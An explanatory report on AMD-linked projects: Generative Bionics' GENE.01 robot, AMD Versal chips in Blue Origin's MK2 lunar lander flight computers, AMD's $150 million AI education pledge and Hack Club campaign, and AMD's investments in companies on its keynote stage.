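The two companies plan to run their first tests in a working shipyard in the first quarter of 2027. Fincantieri is spending almost €100 million on a wider programme of new shipyard technology, according to MarineLink's *Fincantieri Integrates AI, Robotics to Advance Shipyards* (2026), so GENE.01 will probably have to compete with simpler machines. A welding arm on a wheeled base, for example, can't climb a ladder but stays upright if its computer fails.

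### A wave in San Francisco

GENE.01 made its American debut at AMD's Advancing AI event in July. The robot, which is about 1.7 metres tall, waved to the audience, according to Zazoom's *GENE01 il robot progettato dalla startup italiana Generative Bionics* (2026). The wave didn't test the skin or show how the robot reacts to an unexpected push.

AMD also hosted the event itself, and no independent test of GENE.01 seems to have appeared by early December. The published experiments on ergoCub are more detailed, but that robot had a different computer and relied on sensors worn by the volunteer. Generative Bionics could show much more by letting outsiders push GENE.01 while it works and measure how hard it presses against them before it gives way.

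## What will AMD chips do in Blue Origin's Moon lander?

Blue Origin plans to use AMD's Versal chips in the flight computers of MK2, the lander it is building to take astronauts to the Moon's surface. By the time of the keynote, its engineers had built development versions of those computers and run a simulated landing on them, but Blue Origin's John Couluris didn't describe any flight in space. NASA still aims to land a crew in 2028 but hasn't decided whether MK2 or SpaceX's Starship will carry them. AMD doesn't expect a space-qualified version of the chip until 2029.

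### Two landers called Blue Moon

Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded, uses the name Blue Moon for two landers. Mark 1 (MK1) carries only cargo. It can land up to 3 tonnes, according to the space journalist Leonard David, and it needs a single launch of the company's New Glenn rocket.

Mark 2, or MK2, is the crewed lander. *NASA's Human Landing System*, a set of slides by the agency's lander programme manager, Steve Creech, gives its height as 16 metres. Its three engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. The cabin is at the bottom, and astronauts will climb down from it on a ladder. Blue Origin designed MK2 for up to four people, but only two will land on the first missions.

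In May 2023, NASA selected Blue Origin as its second supplier of crewed landers, after SpaceX, under a $3.4 billion contract. At that time, MK2 was due to carry its first crew on Artemis V, a later mission in NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon.

Couluris linked the AMD chip only to MK2. The first MK1, named Endurance, probably has a different computer. Spaceflight Now reported that Blue Origin was already stacking the lander's three main sections in October 2025, and Couluris said in January that the company had first talked to AMD about the chip "only a few months ago". A safe landing by Endurance will be good news for MK2's engines and landing method, but it may not test AMD's chip.

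### What a flight computer does during a landing

A spacecraft in low orbit around the Moon moves at about 1.7 kilometres a second. To land, it has to lose nearly all of that speed in roughly ten minutes, with no air to slow it down. Many times a second, the flight computer estimates the lander's position, speed and tilt, calculates how hard and in which direction the engines should push, and sends them commands.

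The estimate starts with accelerometers and gyroscopes. The computer adds up their readings, so small errors grow. If an accelerometer reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, the estimated position will be wrong by

½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 metres

after ten minutes. NASA requires crewed landers to touch down within 100 metres of their target, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #226*. The computer therefore needs to look outside as well. It can measure its height with radar or a laser, and it can match photographs of craters against a stored map.

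The last part of the descent is easiest to see for a lander coming straight down. At height h and speed v, the engines have to provide an acceleration of

a = v²/(2h) + g

where g is the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared. A lander 1,000 metres up and falling at 40 metres a second needs 0.8 + 1.62 = 2.42. A moment later the computer has new readings and calculates again, which corrects for an engine that pushed slightly too hard.

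Controllers on Earth can't do this job, because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and come back. The calculation itself takes so little computing that Apollo's computer did it in 1969 with about four kilobytes of working memory. Matching photographs to a map and checking the ground for rocks both take far more.

### Why space is hard on chips

Couluris called space "the ultimate edge environment", citing mass, power and radiation. The radiation consists of fast particles from the Sun and distant stars. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of them, but the Moon has no such protection. When a particle passes through a chip, it leaves a trail of electric charge that can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

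Suppose the computer stores the lander's height of 1,000 metres as a binary number, and a particle flips the bit worth 512. The computer now reads 488 metres, and the formula above gives 3.26 instead of 2.42, so the engines push too hard. This would do little harm if a new reading replaced the number a twentieth of a second later, but an error in the program or in the coordinates of the landing site would remain. In Versal and other chips with rewirable logic, a flipped bit can also change the circuit, because the chip keeps its wiring plan in memory.

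Some particles can do worse damage by causing a short circuit inside the chip, known as latch-up. The short circuit continues until the power is cut, and it may burn out the chip before then. Radiation also wears a chip out gradually over months and years.

Weight matters because the lander has to carry propellant for everything on board. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a vehicle's mass before and after its engines burn:

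m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ)

Going from low lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total change in speed of about 3.8 kilometres a second. A hydrogen engine's exhaust speed is about 4.4 kilometres a second, so by the rocket equation the starting mass must be about 2.4 times the final mass. Each kilogram of electronics that makes the round trip therefore needs about 1.4 kilograms of propellant. Power use adds weight too. A computer that draws 50 watts uses 36 kilowatt-hours in a month, and its heat has to travel through metal to a radiator because a fan can't cool it in a vacuum. One chip that replaces several is therefore worth having even if it calculates no faster.

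### Three circuits vote

A common defence against flipped bits is to build the same circuit three times and use whichever answer at least two of them give. If each circuit fails independently with probability p, the chance that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three fail is p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001, this is about 0.000003, or one in 330,000, so the vote fails over 300 times less often than a single circuit. Comparing two circuits would show that there was an error but not which circuit was right, and a lander a few hundred metres up can't stop to find out.

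The system also has to repair errors before they build up. For example, if each circuit has a 0.001 chance of going wrong every hour, then after ten hours without repair each has about a 0.01 chance of being wrong, and the vote has about a 0.0003 chance of failing. If the computer checks and repairs all three circuits every hour, the chance of a failed vote over those ten hours drops to about 0.00003.

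The most important assumption is that the circuits fail independently. A software bug will make all three give the same wrong answer, and a power failure will stop them all. A shared fault with even a one in 10,000 chance of happening is over 30 times more likely than a failed vote. Engineers reduce this risk by using separate chips with separate power supplies, and sometimes a backup program written by a different team. Couluris did not say how many computers MK2 will have or how they will check each other.

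### Is the chip ready for deep space?

Blue Origin is using the second-generation Versal AI Edge family, whose processor cores can run in pairs that carry out the same instructions and compare the results to catch errors. AMD included this feature mainly for cars and industrial machines. Versal chips can also scan the memory that stores their circuit configuration and correct a flipped bit. An ordinary chip with these features may still be vulnerable to latch-up or the stresses of a launch, and only testing can show whether it is.

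In December 2025, AMD said it expected space-qualified versions of this family in 2029. Flight-qualified units of an older relative, the Versal AI Core VC1902, are due in 2027. According to Industrial News' *AMD advances space-grade compute portfolio with new Class Y packaging*, AMD is qualifying a new package for the VC1902 under Class Y, a US military standard for space chips whose packages are not airtight, and is aiming for missions of up to 15 years.

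Blue Origin could still fly the newer chip before 2029. A two-month landing mission is only about 1% of 15 years, so gradual wear is much less of a concern, though a solar storm can deliver a large radiation dose in a few days. The company could test ordinary chips with particle beams, choose the ones that don't latch up, and rely on voting to handle flipped bits. Many satellite makers do something similar, but NASA would have to accept the test results for a crewed vehicle. Blue Origin might also get early units from AMD, or build its final computers around a different chip, since Couluris spoke only of development models.

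AMD has a long record in space, mostly from Xilinx's FPGAs. Su said AMD's adaptive computing lets the Perseverance rover operate autonomously on Mars. The rover's main computer is a BAE Systems processor, but a Xilinx FPGA helps it process images. During the landing in February 2021, this hardware matched photographs of the ground to a map, which is very close to what a Moon lander needs. However, Xilinx built that FPGA with radiation-resistant memory cells, whereas Versal relies more on detecting and correcting errors. The rover's success therefore doesn't prove that the new Versal can survive a Moon mission, though it does show that FPGAs suit the job.

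### What Blue Origin had tested by January

According to Rev, Couluris said AMD sent chips within a few months of the first conversation, and Blue Origin's engineers built them into development flight computers in a couple of months. He said those computers were "flying in our vehicle test bed", and that over the holidays a team used the entire set to successfully simulate a landing on the Moon.

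A vehicle test bed may be a craft that leaves the ground or a laboratory rig with the same wiring as the real vehicle. Couluris didn't say which he meant, but neither would fly in space.

In this kind of simulation, a real flight computer is usually connected to a second computer that simulates the rest of the lander. The second computer calculates the sensor readings and sends them to the flight computer, which sends back engine commands. The second computer then works out how the lander would move and sends the next readings. This is a good way to find software that runs too slowly or parts that don't communicate properly. Getting that far so quickly is impressive and makes Couluris's statement that the work saved "months and months" believable, though he gave no earlier schedule to compare it with.

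One successful simulated landing is weak evidence of reliability. Engineers normally simulate thousands, each with different problems, such as a weak engine, a faulty sensor, or a target slightly away from its mapped position. If 1,000 varied landings produced no failures, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.3%, provided the simulation was realistic. A simulation on the ground also leaves out radiation and the dust that the engines will blow in front of the cameras.

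### Could AI choose the landing site?

Couluris described AI as separate from this basic control. He said Blue Origin's employees already use AI tools for design and analysis, and the company was looking at how to bring AI to spaceflight. There, AI would act as a "copilot" to identify landing sites and detect hazards.

Some of that work doesn't need AI. A laser scanner can measure the height of the ground, and simple geometry gives the slope. If the legs stand eight metres apart and the ground under one side is a metre higher, the lander will tilt by about seven degrees. A neural network could be more useful for interpreting photographs, especially near the south pole, where NASA wants to land. At the pole, the Sun never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon, so a rock one metre high casts a shadow at least about 38 metres long, and the network would have to distinguish harmless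 shadows from holes.

The chip should be fast enough. If a network needed 100 billion operations for each picture, a chip running at a tenth of AMD's peak of 184 trillion operations per second would take about five milliseconds. Getting enough realistic training pictures is harder, and so is proving that the network won't confidently choose a bad spot. The network could serve as a copilot, suggesting a site while ordinary software checks the slope and an astronaut decides.

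Couluris was most enthusiastic about radio astronomy. The far side of the Moon always faces away from Earth, so the Moon blocks Earth's radio noise, and a telescope there could pick up very faint signals. He suggested that AI on a lander could analyse the signals and recommend where the next vehicle should land. In Rev's transcript, he describes sending an MK2 first and then getting the recommendation from an MK1, so he may have mixed up the names.

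His reason was the delay in relaying data back to Earth. A few seconds' delay hardly matters to a stationary telescope, but the amount of data does. A receiver that takes 100 million samples a second, at two bytes each, produces about 17 terabytes a day. A relay link of 100 megabits a second could send only about 1 terabyte a day. Ordinary signal processing, which suits an FPGA, can greatly shrink the data by averaging it, and AI might then pick out unusual signals. The lander's own electronics would also have to emit very little radio noise.

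Firefly may land on the far side of the Moon before Blue Origin does. NASA said in August that Firefly's Blue Ghost Mission 2 is to be the first American landing there, and that it will study the cosmic Dark Ages, the period before the first stars became visible.

### The rocket explodes

Couluris's date of "as early as 2028" was ambitious when he gave it. Under the original plan, MK2's first crewed landing would have been the programme's third, around the end of the decade. NASA had asked SpaceX and Blue Origin for faster proposals in 2025 because of SpaceX's slow progress and China's plans to land a crew, as jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA's Apollo-style Artemis rejig* explains.

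In February 2026, NASA moved the first Artemis landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV, which is targeted for early 2028. Artemis III became a docking test in Earth orbit.

Blue Origin also simplified its plan. It had intended to collect hydrogen and oxygen in Earth orbit in a "transporter", which would then take the propellant to the MK2 lander near the Moon. It will now use transfer stages based on MK1 to push the lander there. Creech said this removed some of the biggest technology risks, according to ISS Tracker's *Revised Artemis lunar lander plans take shape*.

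Then, on 28 May, a New Glenn exploded on its launch pad in Florida during an engine test. Blue Origin traced the accident to an oxygen valve in one of the engines. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wanted another rocket for Endurance, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026). There is no sign that the lander has flown on one. Blue Origin said in June that New Glenn would return to flight by the end of the year. In November the target slipped to January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026).

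Thompson (2026), in *Blue Origin's Lunar Lander Just Passed Its Toughest Test Yet*, reported three days after the explosion that the lander itself, Endurance, had passed testing in a NASA chamber that reproduces the vacuum and temperature swings of space. Endurance is meant to land near the Moon's south pole with cameras that will record how the engines' exhaust disturbs the soil.

| Step | Plan in the first half of 2026 | Position in early December |
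|---|---|---|
| MK1 lands with cargo | Autumn 2026 | Waiting for a rocket |
| MK2 test lander docks with astronauts in Earth orbit (Artemis III) | Mid-2027, then late 2027 | Summer 2027 |
| MK2 lands and takes off without a crew | No firm date | Around early 2028 |
| Astronauts land (Artemis IV) | Early 2028 | 2028, in MK2 or Starship |

The date for the uncrewed landing comes from the chart in Creech's slides.

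### When might the AMD chips fly?

MK2's computers should first fly in space on Artemis III. In July, NASA said Blue Origin's test lander would have all the major electronics, flight software and control systems of MK2. It will launch first and can wait in orbit for up to 30 days. The crew will then arrive in the Orion capsule, and up to two astronauts will enter the lander's cabin. While the two craft are docked, Orion's software will control both.

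If Blue Origin keeps the AMD chips in its final design, they will reach orbit about two years before AMD expects to have a space-qualified version. The flight will test them during a real launch and real docking manoeuvres. It will be a weaker test of their resistance to radiation, because Earth's magnetic field gives a good deal of protection in low orbit. The uncrewed Moon landing would be the first full test.

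NASA still gives 2028 as the year of the crewed landing, and it won't choose a lander until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). That date looks optimistic for MK2. *NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III, a 14-day test flight* (2026) reports that each trip to the Moon needs three transfer stages. If the lander and each stage launch on separate New Glenns, the uncrewed rehearsal and the crewed landing will need eight launches in total, and Artemis III will need another. New Glenn has flown three times. With the rehearsal in early 2028, Blue Origin would also have less than a year to study the results and fix any problems.

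Spacesuits could delay either lander. If Starship goes first, or the whole programme is delayed by a year, MK2 may carry its first crew in 2029 or later, and AMD's space-qualified chip could be ready in time.

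## What is AMD's $150 million for AI education, and where does it go?

AMD has promised $150 million for programmes that bring AI into American classrooms and communities, as its contribution to a White House pledge. It hasn't said publicly who will receive the money, over how many years, or how much of it will be cash. By August 2026, the grants with published amounts that might count towards the total seemed to add up to only about $560,000. AMD has probably spent more than that on hardware, courses and a campaign with Hack Club, a network for teenagers who code.

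### The White House pledge

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI education and set up a task force, which Michael Kratsios chairs. On 30 June, the White House (2025) named more than 60 organisations as the first to sign its Pledge to America's Youth. They promised to provide resources to young people and teachers over four years to help schoolchildren across the country learn about AI. Axios (2025) saw the pledge as part of the administration's embrace of AI companies, in contrast to the Biden administration's focus on safety.

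The signatories can offer money, teaching materials, technology, teacher training, workforce programmes or mentoring. The list ends with "and/or", so any one of these is enough, and a company could meet the pledge just by sending a few engineers to advise pupils. The White House announced no minimum contribution, no penalty for falling short and no reporting requirement.

The task force seems to have asked for some kind of measurement. Learning.com, which sells lessons in computer skills, wrote that it had designed its programme to meet "the goals and metrics requested by the AI Education Task Force". It's unclear what those metrics are or whether anyone collects the results.

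AMD had signed by 8 September 2025, when the White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) listed about 200 organisations. This fits the "over 200 pledges" that Kratsios mentioned at CES, which was a count of signatories. They include Google and Walmart, but also tiny start-ups, campaign groups such as Moms for Liberty, and the Consumer Technology Association, which runs CES. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much help schools will get.

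### Is $150 million a lot?

The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) includes plans from many of the larger signatories but has no entry for AMD. The table compares AMD's CES announcement with four of those plans.

| Company | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | $150 million | Not given | Programmes that bring AI into classrooms and communities |
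| Google | $150 million in grants | Three years | AI education and "digital wellbeing", with $3 million for the non-profit Code.org |
| Nvidia | $25 million | Five years | AI skills for schoolchildren, possibly through grants, donated infrastructure and training |
| Meta | Over $20 million | Not given | AI resources for teachers and students |
| Anthropic | $1 million | Three years | School education in AI and cybersecurity |

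AMD's pledge equals Google's grants in total and is six times the size of Nvidia's, although both companies are much bigger than AMD. But Google's grants come to $50 million a year, while AMD would spend $37.5 million a year if it spreads its money over the four years of the pledge, or $15 million a year if it takes ten.

AMD can easily afford either. Its 2025 revenue was $34.6 billion, according to a footnote in AMD's *Our Approach*, so the commitment is about 0.4% of one year's sales. American public schools have roughly 50 million pupils, so $150 million is about $3 per pupil. It could change a lot for a few hundred schools, but not for every school.

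Some signatories promised results instead of money. Intel (2025) said it would provide curriculum, training and technology to 250 schools, and IBM promised to teach skills to 2 million people by 2028. A company can still "reach" a school without teaching anyone much. But Intel's promise is easier to check than AMD's, because a reporter could ask Intel for the names of the 250 schools and phone them, while AMD hasn't given a number of schools.

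### What AMD left open

AMD described the $150 million in one sentence in its press release, and Lisa Su did the same on stage. She then mentioned research collaborations with more than 800 educational institutions around the world, free online AI courses meant to reach over 150,000 students in 2026, and new coursework, but didn't say whether the $150 million pays for them.

The collaborations are probably not new. In a later post about its 2025–26 corporate responsibility report, AMD wrote that it had donated technology to more than 800 universities, research institutions and non-profits in 2025. If these are the same 800, most were working with AMD before the keynote, and many are outside the United States.

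The online courses are easier to count, but AMD doesn't appear to have published how many people have taken them. "Reach" could mean anything from opening the first page to finishing the course. A week before the keynote, TheCSRUniverse's *AMD Expands STEM and Workforce Development Initiatives* (2025) reported a similar number, saying that AMD had supported more than 150,000 students in India over a year. That total covers different programmes, including science laboratories for schools, so it doesn't show that AMD has met its target for the online courses.

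The starting date is also unclear. Su announced the $150 million in January 2026, but the responsibility post dates the pledge to 2025. Spending from late 2025, including that autumn's Hack Club campaign, may therefore count toward the pledge.

AMD values its donations at market price when it estimates their effect. If it gives a college a server that sells for $200,000 and costs $100,000 to make, it could report a gift of $200,000 while spending half as much. Donating time on cloud GPUs that would otherwise sit idle costs it even less. The split between cash and products matters most to the recipients. A donated server helps a college that needs one, but a school that needs a computing teacher needs cash to pay the salary.

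It's also hard to tell how much of the $150 million is new money. AMD already had a university programme that gives academics free software licences and hardware, according to its *Advancing Innovation Worldwide*. AMD also equips Learning Labs with computers that use its processors. *Our Approach*, a page on its education work, lists labs in nine places, four of them in the United States (Austin, San Jose, Longmont and Fort Collins). If the $150 million includes the existing budgets of programmes like these, the increase could be much smaller.

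### A formula for counting people

AMD publishes one measure of its donations, an estimate that its philanthropy and partnerships benefited 104.8 million people between 2020 and 2025, slightly above its target of 100 million. The estimate includes students who use AMD's computers and also people who might benefit from research done on donated machines.

To estimate the second group, AMD surveyed the recipients of its donations for three years and derived a rule: every $1 million of donated value indirectly benefits 1.08 million people in the first year. It then assumes that the same donation reaches half as many additional people in the second year and a quarter as many in the third. The total for $1 million is

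1.08 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.89 million people

At this rate, $150 million would benefit about 284 million people, or more than four-fifths of the US population. AMD uses the rule for research donations and might not apply it to schools. But a measure that rises automatically with the amount donated can't show whether the donations did any good.

An outside firm has checked AMD's calculations, at the lower of the two usual levels of assurance. The calculations depend on data that AMD gets from recipients and doesn't verify. The target covered only donations agreed by the end of 2025, so even this count would leave out any that AMD agrees later. AMD's current list of goals doesn't include a new education target.

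### From 15,000 sign-ups to 20 teams

The Hack Club campaign is the best-documented part of AMD's work with American teenagers. Su called it "a direct outcome of the AI education pledge". It ran through Blueprint, a programme in which teenagers design their own hardware, such as a small keyboard or a 3D printer. Under the rules AMD (2025) explained that November, participants documented their designs online, could get up to $400 to build an approved one, and earned tickets for prizes as they worked. They could also join workshops and Q&A sessions.

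Su said more than 15,000 high school students signed up. Some may have done little beyond signing up, because AMD gave people aged 19 or over a raffle entry for each teenager they referred. The prize was a Radeon RX 9070 XT, AMD's top graphics card for games.

The campaign ended with an in-person hackathon in the San Francisco Bay Area from 19 to 21 December 2025. Hack Club's *Prototype*, the event page, promised an AMD mini PC, a robot arm from the AI company Hugging Face, and parts to customise it. The students had to complete challenges they would learn about only on the day. Food and lodging were free, and each student could get up to $400 towards a flight.

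AMD's press release says "more than 15,000 student innovators" took part in the hackathon, which can't be right. AMD had planned to invite the top 20 teams. The winning team had three members, and AMD's *Hack. Build. Move* reports that 72 people formed 25 teams at a similar AMD event in Paris. Twenty teams of three would be 60 students, or 0.4% of those who signed up.

The campaign can't have used much of the $150 million. Even if all 15,000 students had received a $400 grant, the total would have been $6 million, or 4%. The real figure is probably far lower, because many people who sign up for a free online programme never finish a project. Neither organisation has made clear how much of the cost AMD paid.

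### The robot that serves drinks

The winners, Team Armtender, were three students aged 17 and 18 from North Carolina, Ohio and Wisconsin. They had never trained an AI model before the hackathon. In a weekend they built what they called a robot barista, which used a motorised wheel to select a soft drink and a robotic arm to serve it.

One model controlled all the robot's tasks. The student who described it to Su called it a vision language model, but she probably meant a vision language action model. Such a model takes in camera images and a description of the task and generates commands for the motors, as O'Neill, Kalade and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning Robotics Vision Language Action Models with AMD ROCm and LeRobot*.

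The students didn't explain on stage how they taught it. The parts list of another team, SolderBuddy, in Hack Club's archive includes a "leader" arm and a "follower" arm, which people commonly use to train this kind of robot by demonstration:

1. A student moves the leader arm by hand. The follower copies the movement and picks up a can, while a computer records the camera images and the positions of the joints.
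2. The student repeats the task many times, with the can in different places. Each attempt is called an episode.
3. The training program gives the model the images from one moment of an episode and asks it to predict the next movement. It compares the prediction with what the student did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.
4. To use the finished model, a computer feeds it new images from the cameras and sends the predicted positions to the motors, over and over again.

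A simple way to measure the error in step 3 is

E = [(â₁ − a₁)² + (â₂ − a₂)² + … + (âₙ − aₙ)²] / n

where a₁ is the position to which the student moved the first joint, â₁ is the model's prediction, and n is the number of joints. If the model predicts 40 degrees for a joint that the student moved to 43, that joint contributes 9 to the sum. An error of one degree contributes only 1, so the training program works hardest on the large mistakes.

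Armtender's members trained their model on MI300X GPUs in AMD's Developer Cloud and ran it on a laptop with a Ryzen AI processor, using three cameras. The training didn't need to be expensive, because developers usually start from a model already trained on data from many other robots, and a short run on one GPU may then be enough. Ten hours at $2 an hour, for example, would cost $20.

The students were struck that the arm tried again when it missed a can, because they hadn't programmed it to. It does this because the model keeps choosing movements based on what the cameras show. After a miss, they show a can on the wheel and an empty gripper, just as they did at the start of the students' demonstrations, so the model reaches for the can as the students did. The students may also have missed a few times while recording and left those attempts in.

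The same method makes such a robot easy to disrupt. The SolderBuddy team had to record all its episodes again after its cameras moved. The model had learned where to send the arm from an object's position in the picture, and what it had learned was wrong for the new camera positions.

One Armtender member, whose mother is a former firefighter, told Su she wanted to build a robot that could enter a burning building before the crew. Smoke would change the robot's camera images far more than shifting the camera does, so she would need a more robust training method.

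Su ended the conversation by giving each of the three a $20,000 educational grant. The grants total $60,000, equal to 0.04% of AMD's $150 million pledge.

### Where has money gone since?

Hack Club and AMD followed Blueprint with Stardance, a nationwide challenge for the summer of 2026 that also involved NASA. AMD said the target was 100,000 sign-ups and included its graphics cards among the prizes. It's unclear how many students joined.

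AMD's largest American education grant with a published amount seems to be $500,000 over three years from its charity, the AMD Foundation. The grant went to a fund for future semiconductor engineers run by the Last Mile Education Fund, which announced it on 31 March 2026. The fund helps students who are close to graduating but might drop out over an expense such as a car repair or a tuition shortfall, usually giving them less than $3,000 within days. At $3,000 each, $500,000 would pay for 166 awards, which could well be a better use of money than many computer labs. But the recipients are college engineering students, so the grant only loosely fits the aim of bringing AI into classrooms, and AMD may not count it toward the $150 million.

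In August, AMD described a day at its Austin campus for more than 60 students from Breakthrough Central Texas, a non-profit that helps young people get to college. The students built and raced solar-powered cars with nearly 30 AMD volunteers. The event was in its fourth year, so it began before the pledge, and AMD didn't mention the $150 million when describing it.

AMD's employees also donate their own money. AMD's *Advancing Community Impact* puts donations through the company's gift-matching and volunteer-reward scheme at $4.5 million in 2025, shared among 5,781 causes of all kinds. AMD would have to spend about eight times that amount each year to use up $150 million in four years. An increase that large should produce public evidence, such as grant programmes that schools can apply to or lists of districts that have received equipment. In its responsibility post, AMD repeated the $150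 million total and said that teachers were using its Learning Labs, but mentioned no such programmes or lists and didn't give an amount spent.

AMD hasn't necessarily broken its promise. It never set a deadline, and if it follows the pledge's four-year period, it has until at least mid-2029. It may also have spent a good deal on donated computing that it hasn't itemised.

### The British and Indian programmes are separate

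In June 2026, AMD (2026) committed up to £2 billion over five years to advanced computing, scientific research and workforce training in the United Kingdom. It named Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge among the institutions involved. Su promised the $150 million for programmes "across the country", meaning the United States, so none of the British money should count towards it.

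The words "up to" also allow AMD to give much less than the full amount. In August it signed a memorandum with the University of Oxford to support a laboratory for open AI research. *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford* (Sencicle, 2026) reports that AMD "would explore" providing computing worth as much as £5 million, which does not commit AMD to providing it.

AMD publishes more detail in India, where the law requires large companies to spend part of their profits on social projects and report on them. AMD India's *Corporate Social Responsibility Report* covers 11 projects by eight partner organisations in the 2025–26 financial year, with 105,189 beneficiaries in total, and gives the organisation, location and number of beneficiaries for each. In one project, the Nirmaan Organization sends a van around Bengaluru to run courses and connect unemployed young people with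 jobs. The report lists 12,127 beneficiaries for that project.

A similar table for the United States would answer most of the open questions about the $150 million. AMD evidently has the staff and methods to produce one, but the White House pledge doesn't require it to.

### Who gains from the courses?

Few schools could buy an MI300X or hire someone who knows how to use it, but companies like AMD can offer both without waiting for a budget vote. Teenagers clearly wanted what Hack Club offered, as its campaign attracted 15,000 sign-ups. Kratsios reported just over 5,000 students for the government's Presidential AI Challenge two weeks before entries closed. Armtender's members had no experience of training AI, and they built a working robot in three days.

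A critic would reply that AMD is paying to train its future customers. Su told the CES audience that the coursework was meant "to promote our open ecosystem". AMD offers university teachers modules that combine its own technologies with basic theory, and students join its developer programme to get into its AI Academy. Few people can write fast software for AMD's GPUs, so the company badly needs programmers who know ROCm, and courses that train them would help it even if it donated no more chips.

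Nvidia has also pledged $25 million for AI education, and is using part of it to adapt its existing training material for schools with the learning platforms Study Fetch and CK-12. Nvidia also has a larger market share to protect than AMD does. If one company's tools are going to be in classrooms anyway, students may be better off seeing a competitor's as well.

How much the commercial motive harms students depends on what they learn. Someone who trains a model in PyTorch on an AMD GPU can use nearly all of that knowledge on an Nvidia one, and a lesson on writing prompts doesn't depend on either company's chips. A course on designing circuits with AMD's FPGA tools is more specific to AMD, although the principles apply to other companies' tools. Students in the FIRST robotics competitions already use an AMD chip, whoever sponsors their team, because the standard controller contains one.

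A more serious problem is that donors tend to give what they make. A district might get more from a trained teacher who stays for ten years than from a room of computers that will be outdated in five, but a chip company can provide computers more easily. Schools also have to maintain donated equipment and find class time to use it. An annual list of recipients and amounts would show whether AMD paid for teachers as well as machines.

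Controlled studies of AI in teaching have found both large benefits and real harm, depending on how students use it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a study of nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some of the students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it, apparently because they had let it do the work. A version that gave hints written by teachers largely avoided the harm but didn't raise exam scores. In a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that a carefully designed AI tutor produced about twice the learning gains of an active-learning class, in less time. Models are much better now, but students are just as tempted to copy answers. These trials tested AI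 as a teacher, whereas most of AMD's programmes teach students to build and use AI, so the findings are most relevant to any part of the $150 million that puts chatbots into ordinary lessons.

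## How much money links AMD to the companies on its stage?

AMD owned shares in five of the eight companies when they appeared at the keynote: Luma AI, Liquid AI, World Labs, Absci and Generative Bionics. Of those investments, only the $20 million in Absci has a published amount. AstraZeneca, Illumina and Blue Origin appear to be customers only. All these links are small compared with AMD's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and of the eight companies only Luma could noticeably affect AMD's sales.

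### Five shareholdings, one published amount

The table shows what AMD held on 5 January 2026, along with each company's known links to other chip makers.

| Company | Did AMD hold shares? | Round and amount | Other chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | Yes | Part of a $90 million round (December 2024) and a $900 million round (November 2025) | Nvidia and Amazon are investors |
| Liquid AI | Yes | Led a $250 million round (December 2024) | Samsung is an investor; the models also run on Apple and Qualcomm chips |
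| World Labs | Yes | Part of the Series B round | Nvidia and Intel invested; RTFM ran on an Nvidia GPU |
| Absci | Yes | $20 million (January 2025) | None named on stage |
| Illumina | No | – | AI partnership with Nvidia; its DRAGEN software also runs on Intel processors |
| AstraZeneca | No | – | Ran its design models on Nvidia GPUs until 2025 |
| Generative Bionics | Yes | Part of a €70 million round (December 2025) | The earlier ergoCub robot uses an Intel processor |
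| Blue Origin | Almost certainly not | – | None named on stage |

The Absci investment is the best documented because Absci's shares trade on the stock market. Absci (2025) announced it on 8 January 2025, along with a plan to run its antibody-design models on AMD's Instinct GPUs. AMD bought 5,714,285 shares at $3.50 each, about $20 million in total. Equibles' *ADVANCED MICRO DEVICES INC* shows that AMD still held them all at the end of that year, when they were worth $19.9 million. AMD had therefore roughly broken even by the time McClain thanked it on stage. Six months later the shares were worth $66.2 million and made up 3.3% of Absci.

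AMD invested in Luma at least twice. Sacra's *Luma AI* reports that AMD and Amazon took part in a $90 million round. AMD's venture capital arm, AMD Ventures, later joined a $900 million round that valued Luma at more than $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI developer Luma AI raises $900M in funding* (2025). Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented AMD, calls AMD's participation "significant" but gives no figure. If AMD supplied a tenth of the $900 million, for example, it would have paid $90 million for about 2% of Luma.

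AMD's share of the Liquid AI round is also unpublished, although SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD* (2024) names AMD as the lead investor. TelecomTalk's *Liquid AI Raises USD 250 Million to Build Worm-Inspired AI Models* puts Liquid's valuation at $2.3 billion. If that figure includes the new money, AMD and at least three other investors together bought about 11% of Liquid.

AMD invested in Generative Bionics four weeks before the keynote. Bloomberg's *Tether Backs Italian Humanoid-Robotics Firm as AI Push Builds* (2025) reported the $81.6 million round on 8 December. Italy's state-backed CDP Venture Capital led it. Duferco joined at the same time as AMD, according to the Italian Institute of Technology's *Born from IIT, Generative Bionics raises €70 million*. Duferco may be the steel maker that Pucci mentioned.

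AMD almost certainly has no significant stake in AstraZeneca or Illumina. Both are listed on American exchanges, where large investors have to report such holdings every quarter. AMD's *Form 13F-HR* (2026) lists only two holdings at the end of 2025, Absci and the electronics manufacturer Sanmina.

Blue Origin is private, so it wouldn't appear in that report. It's also missing from AMD's *認識拓展 AI 的極限的公司*, a list of companies that AMD Ventures has funded. The list is incomplete, with only 55 of the more than 70 companies AMD says it has invested in. But AMD Ventures mostly backs young companies, and Jeff Bezos has paid for most of Blue Origin himself.

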